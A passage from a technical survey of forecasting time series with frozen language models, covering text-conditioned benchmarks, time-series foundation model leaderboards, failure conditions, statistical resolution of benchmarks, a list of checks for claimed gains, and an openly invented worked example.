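$$\text{RCRPS} = c\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\text{CRPS}}_{\text{in}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\text{CRPS}}_{\text{out}} + 10\;\text{CRPS}(v,0)\right]$$

The first two terms are the average CRPS inside and outside the period that the text concerns, so a three-hour event counts as much as the rest of the forecast. The last term penalizes forecasts that break a stated limit, with $v$ measuring the violation, and $c$ puts different tasks on a common scale. Lower scores are better.

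Williams and colleagues prompt a model directly by giving it the history and the text and asking it to write a value for every future time. The table compares this method with *Time-LLM*, *UniTime* and Chronos. *UniTime* normally trains its GPT-2 backbone too, and Chronos cannot take text.

| Forecaster | With text | Without text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, prompted directly | 0.159 | 0.473 |
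| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 0.274 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted directly | 0.290 | 0.421 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, prompted directly | 0.463 | 0.305 |
| *UniTime* | 0.370 | 0.405 |
| *Time-LLM* | 0.476 | 0.458 |
| Chronos-Large | – | 0.326 |

*Time-LLM* did slightly worse with the text than without it. *UniTime* improved by 9% with the text, but the test had no wrong-text control, so the gain could be a general effect of the extra tokens. Llama's error fell by two thirds with the text. That test had no wrong-text control either, but extra tokens alone are unlikely to make a model keep its forecasts within limits given only in the text.

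The comparison tests *Time-LLM* only after its usual training, so it does not show what a frozen model could learn. Williams and colleagues used a version trained on ETTh1, where the text never describes an event that changes the forecast. They note that such systems might improve with suitable training data, which the benchmark does not provide.

As with bike rentals, the benefit of the text depended on model size. The smallest Qwen model got worse with the text, while the 7B model improved by 31%. Large models also failed badly at times. GPT-4o ranked at or near the top on most tasks, but a few of its forecasts missed by more than five times the range of the actual values, which worsened its average score.

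### What a frozen forecaster would have to learn

One of the benchmark's tasks is to forecast a city's electricity use. The accompanying text describes a heatwave that starts at 18:00, lasts about three hours and raises consumption to about five times its usual level. The readings show no sign of it. Suppose the forecast starts at midnight and the city normally uses 20 kilowatts at 18:00. The correct forecast for that hour is then about 100 kilowatts. A frozen system has to solve four problems to produce it.

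1. **Timing.** Patches have positions but no clock times. The prompt must give the start of the forecast, and the system must work out that 18:00 is step 19.
2. **Attention.** The patch vectors must lead the frozen attention heads to the words for the time, the duration and the factor of five. Training can influence this only through the encoder.
3. **Multiplication.** A linear head uses the same weights for every window and can only add up its inputs. The frozen layers must therefore combine the factor of five with the usual load before the head receives the result.
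4. **Scale.** The system forecasts normalized values, so five times the load is not five times the output.

The last problem is easy to miss. If the window has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the usual load has the normalized value $z$, the required output is

$$\frac{5(\mu+\sigma z)-\mu}{\sigma} = 5z + \frac{4\mu}{\sigma}$$

With a mean of 16 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 4, the usual 20 kilowatts normalizes to 1 and the required output is 21. In a city with the same daily pattern but a mean of 32, the patches and the warning would be identical, but the required output would be 37. The system cannot distinguish the two cases unless the prompt also gives the window's mean and standard deviation.

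Training would need many windows with different events, times and factors. Standard forecasting datasets don't include such windows, but a developer could create them by editing real series, as Williams and colleagues did. Changing "five times" to "twice" in the prompt would then be a good test of whether the model uses the text, because its forecast for 18:00 should fall to 40 kilowatts.

Direct prompting avoids most of these problems. The model receives the readings in their original units and writes each forecast next to the time it applies to, using skills it learned from text.

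### Newer models and retrieved text

*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, 2025) tested models ranging from small open ones to the Gemini, GPT and Claude families, and found that they often explained correctly how the text should affect a forecast but then failed to apply the explanation. Better prompting strategies improved performance by 25% to 50%. Sending some tasks to a small model and others to a large one came close to the large model's average accuracy at a much lower cost.

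In practice, someone also has to find the relevant text. In *Dr-CiK*, Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) hid this text among 10,342 documents for 279 forecasting tasks. Many of the documents are distractors, such as a report about a different place or an event outside the forecast period. Forecasts improved substantially when the forecaster received the correct evidence. However, most of the search agents tested found less than 5% of it, and more than 70% of their citations pointed to distractors. Text from these agents often helped little and sometimes made forecasts worse than they were without any text.

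That pattern suggests the forecasters use the text they are given, since the right text improves their forecasts and misleading text can make them worse. But the agents' text also lacked most of the evidence, so this is not a clean test of the effect of wrong text.

### Combining text with a numerical forecaster

In a hybrid system, a time-series foundation model predicts the usual load, and a language model uses the text to determine how to adjust that prediction. The language model in *CTRL* similarly guides corrections to another model's forecasts. For the heatwave, the language model would only have to output "multiply steps 19 to 21 by five". The correction would apply to the load in kilowatts, so normalization would not be a problem.

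The scores in *Context is Key* give some reason to try this. Without text, Chronos was more accurate than the directly prompted Llama, but Llama became far more accurate when it was given the text. Williams and colleagues tested time-series foundation models such as Chronos only on numbers, so they have no result for combining such a model with text.

A multiplier would not be enough for every task. One series in the benchmark records withdrawals from a cash machine that was out of service for maintenance 7 days in every 14, and according to the text, this maintenance will not continue. A numerical model will probably repeat the weeks of almost no withdrawals, and multiplying a value near zero does not recover normal demand. The language model would have to remove those weeks from the history before the numerical model makes its forecast.

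## When does the approach fail, and how can one tell?

A frozen language model is a poor choice for strongly periodic series, for large training sets, and for data unlike those its encoder and head were trained on. Time-series foundation models, some of them smaller than GPT-2, are strong alternatives that forecast new series without further training. Average benchmark scores can hide these failures, so a claimed gain should be put through a series of checks, starting with a comparison against the baselines that are quickest to run.

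### The competition in late 2026

Google released TimesFM-3 on August 31, 2026. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes the model as a transformer with 330 million parameters, trained on more than a trillion time points. Like most frozen language model forecasters, it cuts each series into patches. It can also take related series and known future events as input, and it forecasts nine quantiles for the whole horizon in one pass.

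*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) compares the released foundation models on GIFT-Eval. The table lists some of its results. Each score is a geometric mean of errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | CRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 331 million | 0.456 | 0.667 |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | IBM | 385 million | 0.467 | 0.685 |
| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company | 256 million | 0.474 | 0.687 |
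| Toto 2.0, largest | Datadog | 2.45 billion | 0.476 | 0.696 |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI | 82.5 million | 0.478 | 0.697 |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 119 million | 0.485 | 0.698 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Salesforce | 11.4 million | 0.516 | 0.728 |
| Seasonal naive | – | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Model size makes little difference. The largest Toto 2.0 has 112 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its CRPS is only 4% lower. A specialized architecture may not matter much either. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), a standard transformer's scores on GIFT-Eval were statistically indistinguishable from those of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5.

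None of the 17 leaderboard models that Meyer and colleagues compare is a frozen language model, but they leave out ensembles and fine-tuned systems, so the full leaderboard may include one. *TsLLM* (2025), which adapts a language model to time series, reports a percentage error on GIFT-Eval 0.87 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, but this measure is not comparable with those in the table. Roger and colleagues trained on GIFT-Eval data but scored their systems on 1,000 held-out windows, not on the leaderboard's tests.

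The leaderboard had 27 entries when Salesforce's *Introducing Moirai 2.0* appeared, and 170 by mid-November 2026. Sikder and Pillutla (2026) found in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* that the top ten on September 7 were all agentic pipelines, which select or combine several forecasters for each series. Nine of the ten are listed without code for reproducing their results, so a developer who needs a working model is more likely to choose one from the table.

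Pretrained time-series models need far less memory than a seven-billion-parameter language model, whose weights alone take 14 GB. *LakeFM* (2026) measured a peak of 0.5 GB for Chronos-2 and 5 GB for an older Moirai. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) measured 1.7 GB of GPU memory and about 0.9 seconds per forecast for TimesFM. Speed depends heavily on batch size and hardware. IBM Research reports thousands of forecasts per second for its smallest models. DLinear needs even less computation, taking 0.13 milliseconds per forecast on an ordinary processor in *The Complexity Router* (2026).

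### Freezing a time-series model instead

A developer can also keep a time-series foundation model frozen and train a small part around it. Lyu, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Memory*, did this with Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, Sundial and TimesFM. Their trained part is a small transformer that runs beside the frozen model and corrects its forecast:

1. For each training window, the system finds similar windows in the training data by comparing the frozen model's internal vectors. It shifts these windows to the same level and combines what followed them into a set of quantiles.
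2. The small transformer learns to predict the actual outcomes. It also learns to imitate the quantiles from step 1, but only for windows where their median beat the frozen model's forecast.
3. At test time, the system mixes the two forecasts, with a weight $\alpha$ that the developer tunes on validation data:

$$\hat q = (1-\alpha)\,\hat q_{\text{frozen}} + \alpha\,\hat q_{\text{small}}$$

The mixture had a lower mean squared error than the frozen model alone in all 32 combinations of model and dataset, by 5.8% on average. The average reduction was 6.2% after excluding five combinations in which the frozen model's pretraining data probably included the dataset. Each forecast took about 4% longer. With Chronos-Bolt, LoRA also lowered the squared error on every dataset, but it raised CRPS on ETTh2 and Electricity.

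Part of the gain comes from training on the target dataset, since the frozen model was not trained on it. *AdaCast* (2026) trains a network that generates LoRA corrections for a frozen Chronos-Bolt. When the network trained on the target dataset, the error fell by 5% to 16% on the four ETT datasets, but on datasets absent from its training, the error fell by an average of 2.3%.

On the standard datasets, a frozen time-series model is not clearly better than a frozen language model. On all seven datasets that the two studies share, *TS-Memory*'s errors with Chronos-Bolt are within 7% of those that Tan and colleagues measured for *Time-LLM*, lower on three and higher on four. The studies' settings may differ, but the similar errors suggest that these datasets are too easy for a good backbone to do clearly better than a poor one.

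### Six conditions in which it fails

| Condition | Sign in the results | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly periodic series | Error no lower than that of a seasonal naive or linear forecast | The trained parts can learn a fixed cycle alone |
| Large training set | Lead over a small trained network shrinks as data are added | Few weights can adapt to the data |
| Long horizon | Lead over the seasonal naive forecast shrinks | Errors accumulate, or a large head overfits |
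| Source and target differ | Low error on familiar data, high error on new data | The encoder and head fit the source too closely |
| Noisy input | Small added noise raises the error sharply | Noise distorts the normalization and the patch vectors |
| Miscalibrated tails | Good CRPS but poor coverage of extremes | The training loss ignores the outer quantiles |

Even the best foundation models can lose to simple methods on regular series. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, so no model could have been trained on them. On series from a seasonal ARIMA process with at least four cycles of history, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. That test favors ARIMA, because it has the right form for the data and was given the cycle length. With only two cycles of history, the automatic classical methods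 fell back on non-seasonal models and did badly. A utility with years of hourly load data has enough history to avoid that problem.

*Time-LLM*'s published lead over PatchTST nearly disappears with the full training data. However, a frozen system doesn't always do well with little data. Kumavat and colleagues found that their system improved steadily on Traffic as they added data, but needed the full training set on ETTh1.

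Long horizons are difficult for foundation models too. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides GIFT-Eval's series into eight structural groups. Across these groups, TimesFM-3's error was 51% to 70% of the seasonal naive forecast's at short horizons and 62% to 80% at medium ones, and every group had a higher error at medium horizons than at short ones. In one of Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations, a process grew and then leveled off, but all three foundation models they tested wrongly forecast a decline between 25 and 48 steps ahead. Forecasting the whole horizon at once may help. Meyer and colleagues' smaller model, t0-alpha, does this for up to 1,024 steps, and ranked 12th of 17 models at short horizons but 6th at long ones.

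A language model's contribution can be unpredictable when source and target are mismatched. *LLM Plug-ins Are Not a Free Lunch for Clinical Time-Series Prediction* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one frozen language model layer, inserted between a trained network and its prediction head, for predicting death and deterioration among intensive-care patients. Across three networks, four language models, two tasks and two measures, the layer raised the score in 23 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 24. Layers from medical language models were not consistently better than layers from general ones. A full backbone might do better, because the layer in this test received only one vector per patient and its attention had no sequence to work with.

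Transfer between datasets can still work. Kumavat and colleagues trained their frozen GPT-2 system on one dataset and tested it on others. Its MASE on Weather was 1.181, compared with 1.342 for the seasonal naive forecast, and its error on ETTm1 was about 19% lower than that forecast's. These results show only that the system beat the simplest baseline.

The evidence on noise is more limited. *Predicting the Unpredictable* added random noise to the inputs of its forecaster for chaotic systems. Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to a noise level of 0.01 and then clearly fell. Little can be inferred from this about ordinary series, because any forecaster of a chaotic system would lose accuracy with noisy inputs.

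Tail forecasts often fail because models aren't trained to predict beyond their outermost quantiles. In both Meyer and colleagues' model and TimesFM-3, these are 0.1 and 0.9, so the widest interval either model can give is 80%.

Checking forecasts of rare peaks also takes a lot of data. The load should exceed a correct 0.99-quantile forecast about 10 times in 1,000 hours, with a standard deviation of about 3 if the hours are independent, so a count of 14 would be weak evidence of a problem. Hourly loads are not independent, so a reliable test needs even more hours.

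### How benchmarks hide failure

A benchmark with few datasets cannot detect small differences. Sikder and Pillutla calculate the smallest true difference between two models that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time:

$$\text{resolution} = (t_{0.975,\nu}+t_{0.80,\nu})\times\text{SE}$$

SE is the standard error of the average difference, $\nu$ is the effective number of degrees of freedom, and the $t$ terms are quantiles of Student's t-distribution. GIFT-Eval has 97 configurations, but they come from only 28 datasets by this paper's count, and results on the same dataset tend to be correlated. For neighboring models in the top ten, the typical resolution was 6.8 rank places, while the typical gap was 0.91. Making the resolution as small as the gap would take about 48 times as many datasets.

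GIFT-Eval's resolution was about 5% when measured by average error instead of rank. Studies of frozen language models often use only eight datasets. If differences vary as much across those datasets as they do across GIFT-Eval's, the resolution would be about 10%. Four of the usual eight are ETT datasets, so the actual resolution is probably worse.

The length of the input window can matter more than the choice of model. Sikder and Pillutla cut each foundation model's input history to 512 steps. Errors rose by 15% for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto 1.0, and by 6% for Moirai 2.0. In a smaller test, TimesFM-3's error rose by 32%. Comparing a frozen language model with a foundation model on the same short window can therefore put the foundation model at a large disadvantage.

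Evaluation code can also skip the hardest part of the test. Suppose a test set has 1,000 windows in time order, and the code processes them in batches of 384 but drops the incomplete last batch. It scores 768 windows and skips the final 232, which may be the hardest if the series drifts because they are furthest in time from the training data. A competing system evaluated in batches of 32 would skip only eight windows, so the two scores would cover different data.

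Luck is hard to rule out when a model is tested on a single window. Kumavat and colleagues forecast one window per dataset, and on ETTh1 the MASE rose from 0.386 to 1.277 when they averaged GPT-2's output vectors instead of using the last one. The last vector may well be better, but measuring by how much would take more windows.

Weak or missing baselines can make a new model look better than it is. *TempusBench* criticizes existing benchmarks for having no consistent rules for tuning specialized models. In *The Complexity Router*, small models trained on ETTh1 beat zero-shot foundation models, with a MASE of 0.856 for PatchTST and 0.927 for DLinear, compared with 1.046 for TimesFM-2.5. Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3 with entries in the M4 forecasting competition on 1,000 monthly series and found that it did about as well as the entries ranked fifth to seventh and worse than the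 top four.

Foundation models may also have seen the test data during pretraining. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a finding that only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets were in none of the 22 examined models' pretraining data. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that Chronos-2 was trained on part of GIFT-Eval's training data, which shares properties with the test data. Ebrahim and colleagues found no significant difference between TimesFM-3 and classical methods on 101 economic series recorded after the models' documented training data ended.

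This overlap can unfairly favor a foundation model in a comparison with a frozen language model. But the language model's encoder and head are also trained on numerical series, so their training data should be checked for overlap too.

### Eight checks for a claimed gain

The checks start with the one that takes the least compute. All of them should use the same full set of test windows, and every trained version should get the same tuning effort.

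1. Compare the system with the seasonal naive forecast. If it does no better, there is no reason to continue.
2. Train a linear model such as DLinear on the same data. If its error is as low, the series doesn't need a language model.
3. Remove the language model and retrain the encoder and head.
4. Replace the pretrained weights with random ones, preferably with the same spectrum. Beating random weights means little if the system fails the removal test.
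5. Shuffle the values in the input window, with and without the language model, and compare the rise in error.
6. Test on a dataset from a different source that played no part in training or tuning. Repeat the removal test there.
7. Measure how often outcomes fall inside the stated intervals, separately for each part of the horizon.
8. Repeat every trained version with at least five random seeds and report an interval for the difference between versions.

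Repeating training with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance, but measuring how much it varies between datasets requires more datasets.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer claims that a frozen GPT-2 improves two-day load forecasts for 12 towns. The results below are invented. They are averages over five seeds, except the seasonal naive forecast, which involves no training. The unseen data are hourly water demand from another utility.

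| Forecaster | MASE, towns | MASE, unseen data | Rise in error after shuffling | Coverage of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 0.960 | 0.940 | – | – |
| Linear model | 0.820 | 0.980 | – | – |
| Frozen GPT-2 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 61% | 71% |
| GPT-2 removed | 0.800 | 0.990 | 60% | 74% |
| Random weights, same spectrum | 0.785 | 0.985 | 58% | 72% |

The system passes the first two checks. On the towns, its error is 19% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's and 5% lower than the linear model's.

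The case for GPT-2 itself is much weaker. Removing it raises the error by only 0.020, and a GPT-2 with random weights recovers three quarters of that difference. Shuffling the input hurts the system about equally with and without GPT-2, so there is no sign that GPT-2 helps it use the order of the readings.

On the unseen data, GPT-2 lowers the error by about 6% compared with both removing it and giving it random weights. This is the best evidence in its favor, but the system beats the seasonal naive forecast by only 1% on the same data. The system's 80% intervals are also too narrow, covering only 71% of the actual values.

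Five seeds are too few to tell whether removing GPT-2 changes the error on the towns. In the five runs, removing it changed the error by 0.05, 0.01, −0.01, 0.04 and 0.01. The average change is 0.020 with a standard error of 0.011, which gives a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.050, which includes zero. By Sikder and Pillutla's formula, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected with five seeds is about 0.041, and detecting a difference of 0.020 would take about 14 seeds.

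The forecaster works, but the developer has not shown that GPT-2 improves it. For the 12 towns, the utility should use the version without GPT-2 and widen its intervals. If the utility plans to forecast series from new sources, it should repeat the removal test on several more unseen datasets before ruling out GPT-2.
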